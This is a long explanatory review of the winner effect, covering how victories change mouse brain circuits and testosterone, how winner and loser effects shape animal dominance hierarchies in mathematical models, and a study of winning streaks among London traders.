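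A stronger connection between the amygdala and the hypothalamus therefore doesn't reliably show that a mouse has won. It may instead store a general readiness to attack, and winning is only one way to increase that readiness. Caltech's *How Aggression Leads to More Aggression* reports that the Stagkourakis team also expects training to affect several parts of the brain.

### From five days to ten

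The 2020 experiments had found more spontaneous signaling between cells in the VMHvl of winning mice, but Dayu Lin's team at New York University had seen no such increase. To find out why, Lin's team compared males that had won on one, five or ten consecutive days, and published the results in *Cell* in 2024. The earlier findings differed because the extra signaling was there after five days of winning but gone after ten, as The Transmitter's *Synaptic changes shape winning mice into bullies* reports.

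The changes came in three overlapping stages. Early on, the connection from the amygdala to the VMHvl grew stronger, as in the 2020 experiments. The cells of the VMHvl also grew more spines, tiny outgrowths that receive signals, and temporarily made more connections with one another, which produced the extra signaling. After ten days of wins, the number of spines and the amount of spontaneous signaling had returned to the levels of inexperienced mice. But more of the remaining spines were large and mushroom-shaped, with room for more receptors, and the cells had become more excitable.

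Over the same period, the mice also attacked sooner and for longer as their days of winning increased. Unlike the other mice, the ten-day winners attacked unfamiliar mice even faster than familiar ones. They were still combative after a week alone. Lin describes aggression at this stage as a trait of the animal. Because the unfamiliar mice had never lost to the winner, a victim's memory of earlier defeats cannot explain all of the change.

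To test whether the early strengthening causes the later changes, the team used light to activate the amygdala and the VMHvl together. This strengthened the connection between them, temporarily increased the number of spines and made the mice more aggressive. When the team inactivated the circuit, winning no longer triggered the later changes, including the growth of mushroom-shaped spines. So the amygdala connection seems to start a process that eventually changes the structure of the receiving cells.

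Lin suggests that a temporary response to one win makes sense because the win might have been luck, whereas repeated wins are better evidence of fighting ability. This resembles the self-assessment hypothesis, but the mouse need not hold a separate belief about its ability. Changes in the attack area could make it behave as if it had revised its estimate of that ability.

A lasting change may also be hard to reverse by removing its cause. In a later study, Lin's team examined dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward and learning, by blocking its release into the lateral septum, a region that regulates aggression. Neuroscience News' *Dopamine Drives Aggression Learning in Males* reports that novice males with this block never learned to fight, but experienced males kept fighting. Increasing dopamine release made novices more hostile and had no effect on experienced males. Lin concludes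 in NYU Langone's *Findings May Shed Light on Waning Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs* that aggression needs both dopamine and fighting experience to mature. If so, blocking dopamine might stop the loop from starting but do little once it is established.

### The thalamus as a hub

Nelson, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Molecular and neural control of social hierarchy by forebrain-thalamocortical circuit*, combined resident–intruder fights, which test attack, with the tube test, which mostly tests who gives way. In groups of three or four males that had lived alone, every pair fought in each other's cages for about a week, then took tube tests for another week. The tube results were erratic without the fights, but stable rankings appeared after them. The mice that reached the top had shown less defensive behavior during the fights, such as avoiding their opponent, but had not attacked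 more than the others.

The mediodorsal thalamus, the relay that Zhou and colleagues studied, was again important. It received stronger excitatory signals from the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, in top-ranked mice and stronger inhibitory signals from the basal forebrain in lower-ranked mice. Its cells also fired more readily in top-ranked mice, partly because they had more TRPM3, an ion channel that lets charged particles into the cell.

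From there, the circuit makes the main output cells of the dmPFC more active in winners. It has the opposite effect in the caudal anterior cingulate cortex, a neighboring region farther back, where signals from the thalamus excite inhibitory cells that quiet the main cells. Nelson and colleagues suggest that more activity in the dmPFC may encourage a mouse to approach, while less activity in the cingulate region may dull the mouse's perception of threat.

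Stimulating the thalamus temporarily improved the performance of bottom-ranked mice but did not affect top-ranked ones. Silencing the inhibitory cells in the cingulate region temporarily made top-ranked mice do worse. These results show that the circuit can affect who wins, but not that winning caused all the differences between ranks. Nelson and colleagues did not determine whether the winners already had more TRPM3 before the contests.

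Nelson and colleagues found that destroying cells in the mediodorsal thalamus before mice formed a hierarchy left their rankings unstable, but destroying them afterwards left the existing hierarchy intact. If the memory of victories lay only in the connection from this part of the thalamus, destroying its cells should have erased that memory. Perhaps the memory also forms elsewhere, or moves there with time, as the changes in the VMHvl seem to move from one kind of structure to another. The hierarchy may also have held because the mice remembered which rivals had beaten them.

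Middle-ranked mice that beat lower-ranked rivals still lost to the top-ranked mouse, and their brain activity differed between the two contests. While they were winning, 49% of the recorded cells in the cingulate region became less active and 29% became more active. When they lost, 27% became less active and 42% became more active. In winning mice, activity began to change several seconds before the rivals touched, which suggests that it partly reflects an expectation about that particular opponent. Unlike the ten-day winners in Lin's experiment, middle-ranked mice regularly both win and lose, so they have more opportunity to learn which opponents they can beat.

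The experiments also offer some support for the social-cue hypothesis. Bottom-ranked males did better in 66% of trials when the researchers swabbed them with urine from a top-ranked male. The scent had no such effect in groups with damage to the mediodorsal thalamus. But the urine came from males with an established high rank, so the experiment did not test whether a single win changes how a mouse smells.

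### Easy wins and human brains

The mouse experiments on winning used males, and Scott Russo, a neuroscientist not involved in Lin's study, notes that females have different patterns of aggression. Medical Xpress' *Researchers discover region of male mice brain involved in asserting dominance* (2017) reports that Hu's team planned to study females next.

Lin's team also made winning easy by using non-aggressive males as intruders, as NYU's *Artificial Triggering of the Plasticity Cascade in VMHvl Cells Enhances Aggression* explains. The analysis included only residents that attacked and won consistently, so it would have left out mice that won at first and then stopped attacking. This objection applies less to the experiments in which researchers triggered or blocked the brain changes themselves.

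If opponents are so weak that a resident almost always wins, researchers also cannot measure whether his chance of winning has risen, though they can measure whether he attacks sooner or for longer. The VMHvl experiments therefore support the claim that winning increases aggression, but not that aggression makes the next victory more likely. Zhou and colleagues found that artificial wins led to further wins, but Hu attributes this to perseverance rather than aggression. The two sets of results cannot simply be combined into one loop of winning and aggression, because they concern different kinds of contest and different changes in behavior.

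Ten days is also a short time to keep winning. Mice in other studies have won daily for 20 days, as in *Neurotransmitter Genes in the Nucleus Accumbens*, but even that is far shorter than the years some leaders hold power.

In people, the evidence comes mainly from brain imaging. Nelson and colleagues cite studies in which seeing someone of higher status engaged one part of the prefrontal cortex, and knowing one's own status involved the anterior cingulate area. These findings are correlations, and no experiment has shown that repeated success strengthens a particular connection in the human brain and that this makes people more dominant.

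Hu has suggested that athletes might build confidence by winning a video game before an important match. Researchers could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning athletes to an easy or a hard game. The Overwatch experiment was similar, but its players then played another round of the same game, so it did not test whether success carries over to a different activity.

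## Testosterone's part in the loop

Popular accounts often attribute the winner effect to testosterone, on the theory that a win raises the hormone, which then helps bring the next win. The idea owes much to bird research. In 1990, John Wingfield and colleagues proposed the challenge hypothesis, which holds that a male's testosterone rises when other males challenge him and that the rise prepares him for further contests.

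Male birds that help raise their young have low testosterone outside the breeding season and higher levels during it. Under the hypothesis, their testosterone peaks only when they face rivals. Staying at the peak would be harmful, because high testosterone can reduce a father's care for his young, weaken his immune system and expose him to injury. A brief rise avoids much of that harm. Comparisons between species of birds and fish broadly fit the hypothesis, but *Harem-holding males do not rise to the challenge* describes the support from mammals as less conclusive.

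Allan Mazur's biosocial model of status predicts that testosterone will rise after a victory and fall after a defeat, whereas the challenge hypothesis does not specify whether winners and losers should respond differently. The loop depends on this difference, because an equal rise in both rivals would give the winner no advantage.

### Rigged wins in California mice

California mice are well suited to testing these ideas because the males defend territories all year and help raise their young. In *Winning fights elevates testosterone levels in California mice*, Oyegbile and Marler (2005) gave four groups of ten males zero, one, two or three wins. The males fought in their home cages against smaller, mildly sedated intruders that had lost before. Two days after this training, each male met a larger, fully alert intruder that had won a fight the previous day.

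Males with three earlier wins won this harder fight significantly more often than males with none, while males with one or two did not clearly differ from either group. Testosterone, measured 45 minutes after the test, was higher in males with two or three earlier wins than in mice that had not fought. The experiment is close to the comparison needed to test whether wins build on each other. But groups of ten are too small to show that the effect starts at the third win, because a smaller effect of one or two wins could easily have gone unnoticed.

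Males attacked sooner after one win, but further wins did not make them attack any sooner. Their opponents froze sooner when facing a male with three earlier wins than one with two, even though the three-win males attacked less overall. Oyegbile and Marler suspect that the three-win males gave off a signal the experiment did not measure, such as a posture, sound or scent, which would fit the social-cue hypothesis. But the comparison covers only the 26 males that won the test fight, so the groups compared may also have differed in strength.

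Researchers took the blood samples after the test fight, so the testosterone in them cannot have caused that victory. To test for cause and effect, researchers had to control the hormone. Fuxjager, Trainor and Marler (2017), in *What can animal research tell us about the link between androgens*, describe how a team did this in 2004. The team castrated male mice to prevent natural testosterone pulses and gave them implants that kept the hormone at its normal resting level. After a fight, some received an injection that imitated the natural pulse, which reaches three to five times the resting level and lasts about ten minutes. These males were more aggressive in fights days later.

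Fuxjager, Oyegbile and Marler (2011), in *Independent and Additive Contributions of Postvictory Testosterone and Social Experience*, then separated the effect of the testosterone pulse from the effect of winning. They prepared 65 males in the same way and gave them either three wins or three handling sessions, each followed by testosterone or salt water. All the males then faced a larger opponent that had recently won.

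| Experience | With testosterone pulses | Without pulses |
|---|---|---|
| Three wins | Full winner effect | Intermediate winner effect |
| Handling only | Intermediate winner effect | No winner effect |

Testosterone pulses and earlier wins therefore each helped males even without the other. Males with both won more fights than males with pulses alone, but they did not attack sooner or more often, so an increase in measured aggression does not explain their additional victories.

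The pulse also depends on where a mouse wins. *How and why the winner effect forms* (Fuxjager and Marler, 2009) reports that California mices that won in an unfamiliar cage had no testosterone pulse and did not develop a full winner effect. White-footed mice, a less territorial relative, had neither a pulse nor a full winner effect. But *Species differences in the winner effect disappear* (2011) reports that they developed a strong winner effect when researchers gave them testosterone after their victories. Evolution may have weakened the loop in this species by removing the pulse while leaving the brain able to respond to testosterone.

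A testosterone pulse may also make a male prefer the place where he won. *Testosterone pulses paired with a location induce a place preference* reports that wild California mice injected with testosterone at their nests spent more time there, even days after the hormone had returned to its resting level. A mouse that wins at home may therefore become more committed to defending his territory without wanting to dominate mice elsewhere.

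The loop might strengthen as it runs. According to the 2017 review by Fuxjager and colleagues, winning increases the number of cells with testosterone receptors in brain areas involved in reward and social behavior. If so, a testosterone pulse of the same size could have more effect after several wins than after one.

### A smaller response in people

Geniole, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of competition outcome on testosterone concentrations in humans*, combined 60 effect sizes from more than 2,500 people. Testosterone rose more in winners than in losers, by 0.20 standard deviations. On average, it rose by about 8% in winners and hardly changed in losers. The rise in winners is small compared with the mouse pulse, which is three to five times the resting level.

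The results varied widely, and about 65% of the variation came from differences between the studies rather than from chance.

| Type of contest | Difference between winners and losers (D) |
|---|---|
| Outside the laboratory | 0.43 |
| In the laboratory | 0.08 |
| Result decided by play | 0.35 |
| Result rigged by researchers | 0.03 |
| Longer than 15 minutes | 0.43 |
| 15 minutes or less | 0.01 |

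The rigged contests matter most for the loop because only they avoid self-selection. The estimated effect in these contests is 0.03, with a margin of error from −0.08 to 0.14, so there may be no effect. But many were short laboratory games, which people may care about less than real matches. In *Tandem Androgenic and Psychological Shifts in Male Reproductive Effort*, researchers manipulated the apparent result of a race between men. Afterward, the supposed winners had clearly higher testosterone than the supposed losers (d = 1.07).

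The contrast between laboratory contests and sports has also reversed over time. John Archer's 2006 meta-analysis, based on only 12 effect sizes, found a larger difference in the laboratory (0.38) than in sports (0.05). Geniole and colleagues found that most groups of studies contained more significant results than would be expected from their small samples. Selective publication could explain this, although their test for it is unreliable when results vary so much.

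In some experiments, testosterone rises more in losers than in winners. *Testosterone response to competition in males is unrelated to opponent familiarity* (Oliveira, Uceda and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest in which 19 pairs of men raced to connect numbers in a grid, with one man in each pair secretly given longer sequences. Average testosterone rose from 120 to 151 picograms per milliliter in the losers but did not change significantly in the winners. The losers had started with less testosterone and ended level with the winners, so part of their rise may have been a return to normal. The researchers also kept the contest tied until the last four rounds, and they suggest that such a close defeat may leave people wanting to compete again.

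Competing in a team can change the testosterone response too. Oxford, Tiedtke and colleagues (2017), in *Endocrine and aggressive responses to competition are moderated by contest outcome*, randomly assigned 326 people to win or lose a test of quick responses, alone or in pairs, against opponents who were actually video recordings. Men who won alone ended with more testosterone, relative to their starting level, than men who won in pairs. Women who were not taking oral contraceptives showed the opposite pattern. Women who lost alone also ended with relatively more testosterone than women who won alone.

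Before each round, the participants chose how loud a blast of noise their opponents would hear if the opponents lost. Losers chose louder blasts than winners, and their choices had no direct connection with testosterone. The losers may have been retaliating, since they heard eight blasts while winners heard only two.

Carré, Campbell and colleagues studied both human links in one experiment, reported in *Changes in testosterone mediate the effect of winning on subsequent aggressive behaviour* (2013). They had 237 students play a boxing or volleyball video game that was secretly set to be very easy or very hard. The students then played another game against a supposed stranger, in which they could press buttons to earn points, protect them or take the stranger's. They could not keep the points they took, so taking them was counted as aggression.

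Testosterone rose in male winners relative to male losers (d = 0.71), but women showed no such difference. Men with larger rises were more aggressive, and this relationship was almost identical in winners and losers. Carré and colleagues concluded that winning affected men's aggression through testosterone.

But winners overall were not detectably more aggressive than losers. Winning could still increase aggression through testosterone if it also reduced aggression in some other way. The experiment also controlled who won but not the men's testosterone levels. Some men may have found the game more exciting, for example, which could have raised both their testosterone and their aggression.

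A 2020 meta-analysis by Geniole, Carré and others found that changes in testosterone correlate only weakly with human aggression (r = 0.108).

### Multiplying the two human links

If winning raises testosterone by 0.20 standard deviations relative to losing, and each standard deviation of testosterone goes with 0.108 standard deviations of aggression, the effect of a win through this route is

0.20 × 0.108 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations of aggression.

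The units do not quite match. The 0.20 is relative to the standard deviation of testosterone levels across people, while the 0.108 is relative to the standard deviation of changes in testosterone, which is smaller. Levels before and after a contest correlate at about 0.76, so the standard deviation of the changes is about √(2 × (1 − 0.76)) ≈ 0.69 times that of the levels. Dividing 0.20 by 0.69 gives about 0.29, and multiplying that by 0.108 gives about 0.03.

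With an effect of 0.03, a randomly chosen winner would be more aggressive than a randomly chosen loser about 51% of the time. An experiment would need about 32,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect.

The loop is complete only if the extra aggression also helps the person win. A generous assumption is that a one-standard-deviation increase in aggression raises the chance of winning the next contest by 30 percentage points. A win would then raise that chance by about one point compared with a loss, which is a loop gain of about 0.01. The earlier estimate from animal contests, which included every route from one win to the next, was 0.33.

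The calculation assumes that the correlation between testosterone and aggression is entirely causal. If part of it comes from something else, such as excitement, the true effect is smaller still. The calculation also assumes that averages from very different studies apply to the same people, and that the effects of several wins do not build up, though they may in mice.

The loop could be stronger in some groups. Among the men in the video game experiment, changes in testosterone accounted for about 7% of the variation in aggression, a correlation of about 0.27. Multiplying this by the difference of 0.71 between winners and losers gives 0.19 standard deviations of aggression. With the same generous assumption about winning, the gain is about 0.06, still far too low for the loop to run away.

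Testosterone may also affect behavior that the calculation leaves out, such as financial risk-taking. The 2017 review by Fuxjager and colleagues cites an experiment in which men given testosterone rated themselves as more physically dominant, so the hormone might affect self-assessment directly. Carré and colleagues cite experiments in which testosterone led women to make fairer offers in a bargaining game and to cooperate more. If these women were seeking status, their behavior was closer to prestige than to dominance.

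### Winner effects without testosterone

In some animals, the winner effect seems to require androgens (testosterone and related hormones). *Androgen modulation of social decision-making mechanisms in the brain* describes an experiment on cichlid fish in which previous winners normally won about 90% of their next fights. Blocking the effects of androgens reduced this to chance. But giving androgens to losers did not reverse the loser effect, according to *Aminergic Control of Social Status in Crayfish Agonistic Encounters*.

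In mangrove killifish, testosterone appears to help a fish win without carrying the effect of one win over to the next. *Winner and loser effects are modulated by hormonal states* notes that individuals with more testosterone are more aggressive and more likely to win. But in hermaphrodites, wins and losses affected later contests without changing androgen levels, according to *Sexual phenotype drives variation in endocrine responses to social challenge*.

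Crickets do not rely on testosterone. In *Winning Fights Induces Hyperaggression via the Action of the Biogenic Amine Octopamine*, Rillich and Stevenson (2011) staged knockout tournaments in which winners fought winners. With five minutes between rounds, a typical fight lasted 6 seconds in the first round and 11 in the third. With 20 minutes between rounds, fights did not get longer. Both tournaments selected winners in the same way, so stronger crickets reaching the later rounds cannot alone explain the longer fights.

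Blocking octopamine receptors eliminated this increase, but blocking the receptors for two related messengers, dopamine and tyramine, did not. Rillich and Stevenson (2015), in *Releasing stimuli and aggression in crickets*, later found that octopamine makes fights escalate and continue but does not affect whether a cricket starts one.

Crickets can become more aggressive without a complete victory. They did so after two opponents retreated without fighting, and they fought for longer after two fights that researchers had interrupted before either side won. Octopamine in the blood rises almost fivefold after a fight, in winners and losers alike, so physical effort may account for part of the effect.

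Octopamine has almost the opposite role in crayfish. Inexperienced crayfish injected with it tended to lose to smaller rivals, as if they had already been defeated, while small crayfish given serotonin, another chemical messenger, tended to beat larger ones.

Even in mice, aggression can increase without a rise in testosterone, as it did when Stagkourakis and colleagues strengthened the attack circuit with light.

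## How winning and losing build hierarchies in groups

After a contest between two animals in a group, the winner effect makes the winner more likely to win again, and the loser effect makes the loser more likely to lose again. Together, these effects might sort animals that start out identical into a dominance hierarchy, a ranking by who beats whom. In small groups the ranking is often linear, meaning the top animal dominates all the others, the second dominates all but the first, and so on.

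### The Bonabeau model

Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1996), in *Mathematical Model of Self-Organizing Hierarchies in Animal Societies*, built a widely cited model of this process. It grew out of work on paper wasps, which are more likely to dominate a nestmate the larger the share of past encounters they have dominated. Each animal i has a dominance score Fᵢ, a number that records its past wins and losses and starts at zero. The model then repeats four steps:

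1. Two animals, i and j, meet.
2. Animal i wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(Fᵢ − Fⱼ)/F₀)).
3. The winner's score rises by η and the loser's falls by η.
4. Until the next fight, all scores fade toward zero, losing about 63% of their value in a time T₀.

The formula in step 2 is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that starts near 0%, passes 50% when the scores are equal and levels off near 100%. F₀ sets how much a lead matters. An animal that is F₀ ahead wins 73% of the time, and one that is 2F₀ ahead wins 88%. T₀ is the group's memory time. (The original model used a slightly different rule for fading and allowed wins and losses to count differently.)

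If F₀ is 1 and η is 0.7, an animal that has just won has a 67% chance of beating an inexperienced rival, which is a typical winner effect. In the example below, three identical animals fight in turn, and all scores fade by 10% after each fight.

| Fight | First animal's chance | Winner | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50% | A | 0.63 | −0.63 | 0 |
| A against C | 65% | A | 1.20 | −0.57 | −0.63 |
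| B against C | 52% | B | 1.08 | 0.12 | −1.20 |

A now has a 72% chance of beating B and a 91% chance of beating C, although only luck has separated them. If they all rested while their scores faded 30 more times, A's chance against C would fall back to 52%.

### When equality breaks down

Whether a lucky lead grows or fades depends on how often the animals fight. *A piecewise linear model of self-organized hierarchy formation* (Miyaguchi, Miki and Hamada, 2020) makes the threshold easier to calculate by replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line. The chance of winning rises evenly from 0% for an animal 2F₀ behind to 100% for one 2F₀ ahead. For an animal with a lead of x, the chance of winning therefore exceeds the chance of losing by x/(2F₀).

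The scores in a group of N animals come to add up to zero, so an animal with score F leads the others by an average of F × N/(N − 1). If each animal fights γ times per unit of time, then

score gained per unit of time = γη × N/(N − 1) × F/(2F₀)

score lost to fading per unit of time = F/T₀

Dividing the first by the second gives the loop gain:

loop gain = (γηT₀/F₀) × N/(2(N − 1))

Below one, a lead fades faster than new wins rebuild it, and the group returns to equality. Above one, even a tiny lead grows.

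In a large group with a typical winner effect, one fight per memory time gives a gain of about 0.35, close to the earlier estimate of 0.33, which assumed that only the latest result counts. But wins accumulate in this model, so the gain exceeds one at three fights per memory time. The same winner effect can therefore fade among animals that rarely fight and create a hierarchy among animals that fight often. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that each fight changes the scores only a little.

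Growth stops because no animal can win more than 100% of its fights. Just above the threshold, the group can split into two classes, and the upper class always beats the lower one. After that, only fights within a class can separate its members further. If each class contains half the group, about half of all fights are within a class, so the gain within a class is half the overall gain. Neither class splits until the overall gain reaches 2.

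Three equal classes can be stable at gains between 1.5 and 3. A complete linear order requires a gain above N/2, which is 2 in a group of four and 16 in a group of 32. This may be one reason researchers mostly report linear hierarchies in groups of fewer than about ten animals.

The ranks need not be permanent. Miyaguchi and colleagues simulated 32 animals at a gain of 1.5. Animals rarely changed class when each fight was worth up to 2% of F₀. They often did when each fight was worth up to 3% or 4%, with correspondingly fewer fights. The group was still unequal at any moment, but over a long enough time every animal had about the same average score.

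In the original model, animals wander over a grid and fight when they meet, so crowding determines how often they fight. In later simulations, inequality rose smoothly with crowding, without a sharp threshold. Stauffer, in *Phase transition in hierarchy model of Bonabeau et al*, restored the threshold by making wins and losses matter more in a group that is already unequal. With this kind of feedback, *Sociophysics Simulations* puts the threshold at about 32% of grid sites occupied. A perfectly equal group would stay equal at any density under this rule, so the simulation treats the group as unequal for the first ten steps to let a hierarchy form.

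Animals can also avoid fights. *Self-organizing social hierarchies in a timid society* simulates animals that move to an empty site if they can and otherwise fight their weakest neighbor. Because of this caution, a hierarchy takes longer to emerge.

### Despots and elites

In the Bonabeau model, a win is worth the same whoever the loser is. Hickey and Davidsen (2017), in *Self-organization and time-stability of social hierarchies*, instead have the winner take a fixed fraction, δ, of the loser's status. If δ is 0.2, an animal with status 3 gains only 0.2 by beating an animal with status 1, but loses 0.6 if it is beaten. The probability that the higher-status animal wins is

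1/(1 + (S₂/S₁)^α)

where S₁ is its status, S₂ is its rival's, and α measures how strongly status decides fights. At α = 0, every fight is a coin toss. At α = 1, the animal with status 3 wins 75% of the time, so its average gain is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0. The small reward for beating weak rivals exactly cancels the advantage of high status. At values of α below 1, the higher-status animal loses status on average.

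Hickey and Davidsen nevertheless found that every positive α eventually produces a single despot with almost all the status. This happens because an animal that has lost nearly all its status almost never wins again, and each defeat takes a further fraction of what it has left. At α = 0 it could still recover, because it would win half its fights.

The collapse can take a very long time. For a group of 100 with δ = 0.2, the fitted formula gives a timescale of about 31,000 fights per animal at α = 1 and 1.3 million at α = 0.5. An observer could easily mistake a group changing this slowly for a stable one.

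Rank can also build up without any change in the winner. *Emergence of Hierarchy in Networked Endorsement Dynamics* (Kawakatsu, Chodrow and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which an individual's rank comes entirely from others' endorsements, which gradually fade. Losing a fight to a rival counts as endorsing that rival. This resembles the social-cue hypothesis, because winning feeds back through how others treat the winner.

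At each step, a randomly chosen individual i endorses some individual j. The chance that it picks j is proportional to

e^(β₁sⱼ + β₂(sᵢ − sⱼ)²)

where s is an individual's current score. A positive β₁ means a preference for high-ranking individuals, and a negative β₂ means a preference for individuals of similar rank. Equality becomes unstable when β₁ passes a threshold, whatever the value of β₂.

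The outcome depends on how the model turns endorsements into scores. With SpringRank, which gives more weight to endorsements from high-ranking individuals, the threshold for β₁ is about 2. Just above it, several individuals can share the top rank, but as β₁ increases further, only one remains there. With the two other methods that Kawakatsu and colleagues tried, one individual receives nearly all the endorsements. In simulations with SpringRank, the hierarchy fluctuated a lot when individuals had no preference for others of similar rank (β₂ = 0), but ranks stayed almost constant when they did.

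| Model | Single despot | Linear order | Changing ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonabeau model, as simplified by Miyaguchi and colleagues | Possible just above the threshold | At high gain | When each fight counts for a lot |
| Hickey and Davidsen | Eventually, for any positive α | Graded ranks, often for a long time before the collapse | Mainly when δ is large |
| Kawakatsu and colleagues | When β₁ is high | Not typical; a small elite is more common | When there is no preference for similar rank |

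### Tests on hens, goats and parakeets

In *Data-Based Analysis of Winner-Loser Models of Hierarchy Formation in Animals*, Lindquist and Chase (2009) tested three models, including a version of Bonabeau's model without fading, against data from 14 groups of four hens. Observers had recorded every physical attack for 12 hours over two days, starting when the hens first met. Almost all of the 7,257 attacks were pecks.

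All 14 groups of four hens formed a linear hierarchy. If a coin toss had decided which hen dominated in each pair, a group would be linear only 37.5% of the time, and all 14 would be linear about once in a million tries. The Bonabeau model also produces linear hierarchies, but in a simulation it fixed the ranks too quickly, by the fifth attack. In the hen group used for comparison, the top hen took longer to emerge, and the bottom two took longer still to separate.

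The logistic curve fit the data only partly. According to the best fit, a hen with ten more net wins than her rival should have won 71% of their encounters. But hens with the better record generally won about 10 percentage points less often than the curve predicted.

The hens also attacked in bursts, with one hen pecking the same victim many times in a row. Single pecks were about 40 times as common as bursts of ten, and the longest burst had around 120 pecks. The models select the pair anew for each contest, so they do not produce these long runs. Lindquist and Chase also counted each peck as a separate win, so a burst of 30 raised a hen's score 30 times. A model that treated a whole burst as one contest might have fitted the data better.

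Bursts may not need a winner effect. *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* describes simulations with DomWorld, a model in which animals also move around and meet those nearby. About half of all interactions belonged to bursts, even with the winner and loser effects switched off.

DomWorld was less accurate at reproducing pair-flips, in which the loser of one encounter wins the next against the same opponent. Only 1.9% of the hens' attacks were pair-flips, and half of those came within a group's first 60 attacks, as pairs tried out both directions of attack before settling on one. In DomWorld, pair-flips were not concentrated at the start.

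*Network Hawkes Process Models for Exploring Latent Hierarchy in Social Animal Interactions* (Ward, Wu and colleagues, 2020) models the timing of fights in groups of 12 mice. In the model, each win temporarily raises the rate at which the winner beats the same rival again, which produces bursts of fights. The model fit better when each pair could switch between active and quiet periods. But it gives every mouse a fixed underlying rank, so it describes the timing of fights within a hierarchy and does not explain how the hierarchy arose.

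Other models fit animal data better, but on easier tests. Hickey and Davidsen compared theirs with four summers of records on 26 female mountain goats. With δ = 0.01 and α = 0.99, it reproduced the goats' stable ranks and rare upsets. However, older goats almost always beat younger ones, so a model that simply ranked the goats by age might have done as well. The simulated herd would collapse into despotism on a timescale of about 59 years, but mountain goats live only 12 to 15 years, so births and deaths would intervene. (Their general formula gives a vastly longer time at these settings, so it evidently does not hold for such a small δ.)

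Kawakatsu and colleagues fitted their model to 1,799 fights in two groups of parakeets. SpringRank predicted the fights best, which suggests that it matters whom a bird beats as well as how often it wins. The estimates of β₁ were 3.03 and 2.86, well above the threshold of 2. The influence of a fight halved in 1.7 weeks in one group and 0.8 weeks in the other, but these figures rest on only four weekly observation periods. The threshold is also only approximate when this influence fades so quickly. None of the three scoring methods includes a fixed strength for each bird, so the comparison cannot rule out that some parakeets were simply stronger.

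### Did the winners start out stronger?

Differences in size or temperament could produce a hierarchy without any feedback. In *Behavioural and neural correlates of social hierarchy formation in a sex-changing fish*, groups formed hierarchies quickly and larger fish ranked higher. Such differences could also explain part of the hens' rising curve. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1999), in *Dominance Orders in Animal Societies*, themselves warned that apparent winner and loser effects are equally consistent with differences present from the start.

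*The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies* (Chase and Lindquist, 2016) describes an experiment that tested whether the same fish would form the same hierarchy twice. Cichlids met, spent two weeks apart so that they would forget one another, and then met again. When only two fish met, the same one dominated both times in 94% of pairs. In groups of four, the same fish dominated both times in only 75% of pairs, and 73% of the groups formed a different hierarchy the second time. Chance alone would give 50% of pairs, so lasting differences between the fish still mattered in groups, but they did not determine the ranking.

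Mice can also change rank when they are put in a new group. In *Rapid changes in plasma corticosterone and medial amygdala transcriptome profiles*, researchers regrouped male mice with others of the same former rank. All 52 groups formed new linear hierarchies within 70 minutes. This included the groups made up entirely of former top males, so most of those males must have lost their top position. The result does not show that feedback from winning and losing produced the new ranks, because former top males may still differ in strength.

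Feedback can also amplify prior differences between animals. Below the threshold, it amplifies a lasting advantage just as it amplifies a single win, so at a gain of 0.33 a small advantage in size has about 1.5 times its normal effect. Above the threshold, luck can give even identical animals different ranks. Schulze and Stauffer, in *Phase diagram in Bonabeau social hierarchy model with individually different abilities*, found that giving simulated individuals different abilities had little effect on where the transition from equality to hierarchy occurs.

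Winner and loser effects may also be weaker in groups, which is a harder problem for these models. In another cichlid experiment that Chase and Lindquist describe, previous losers lost 87% of their next contests when they met one opponent alone, but only 59% in groups of four, which was not significantly different from chance. This species showed no winner effect in either setting. On the logistic curve, this drop means that a loss changes the score only about a fifth as much in a group. The fish would then have to fight about five times as often to reach the same loop gain.

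Chase and Lindquist propose a model with two rules and no winner or loser effects. Every pair fights, and loops in which A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A turn into linear orders much faster than linear orders turn into loops. In simulations, these rules produced hierarchies that were mostly linear but occasionally and briefly were not. About half the hen groups showed this pattern at some point, and one switched between linear and non-linear nine times in two days. The Bonabeau model can produce such a loop through a chance upset, but the loop cannot last because A's score cannot be above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's at the same time. The second rule describes what the hens do without explaining why, though Lindquist and Chase suspect that they watch one another's fights and adjust their own behavior.

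The process that creates a hierarchy may also differ from the one that preserves it. *The centennial of the pecking order* summarizes a review's conclusion that one set of behaviors and signals establishes a hierarchy and another maintains it. Once ranks are established, threat displays replace most fights, so an animal may keep its position for a long time without winning many new contests.

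## Winning streaks and risk-taking among financial traders

Trading can be used to test part of the winner-effect loop in people, namely whether success makes them take bigger risks and whether testosterone is the reason. Traders can win day after day, and their accounts record how much they won each time. But a profitable trader has not necessarily dominated anyone, since making money need not involve force or intimidation.

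### Seventeen traders over eight days

In *Endogenous steroids and financial risk taking on a London trading floor*, Coates and Herbert (2008) followed 17 male traders for eight consecutive business days. *Testosterone-fuelled traders make higher profits* (Yong, 2008) reports that the men were 18 to 38 years old and made trades worth £100,000 to £500 million. The traders gave saliva samples at 11 a.m. and 4 p.m., before and after the bulk of the day's trading, and recorded their profit or loss each time.

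According to the University of Cambridge's *Research provides insight into irrational decision making during crashes and bubbles*, a trader's testosterone was higher on days when he made more than his average daily profit for the previous month. Traders also made more money on days when their testosterone was already high at 11 a.m. The first finding could mean that profits raise testosterone, but profits made later in the day cannot have caused the high morning levels.

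Something else may have caused both the high testosterone and the profits. Some trading took place before 11 a.m., so early gains could have raised a man's testosterone and also predicted a profitable day. Coates and Herbert did rule out some alternatives. Daily questionnaires turned up no important personal news, and testosterone peaked on different days in different traders, which is evidence against a market-wide cause.

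The testosterone findings also concern profit, not risk. If a trader's bets make money on average, doubling their size doubles both his expected profit and the typical swings in his profit. But he could also earn more by choosing better trades, without larger swings. Higher profits alone therefore don't show that a man with high testosterone took more risk.

The sample probably favored men for whom risk paid off, because the traders received no salary or bonus and lived on their profits. "You make money or you leave," Coates told the Daily Herald. Among traders who lose money on average, a greater appetite for risk would have led to larger losses.

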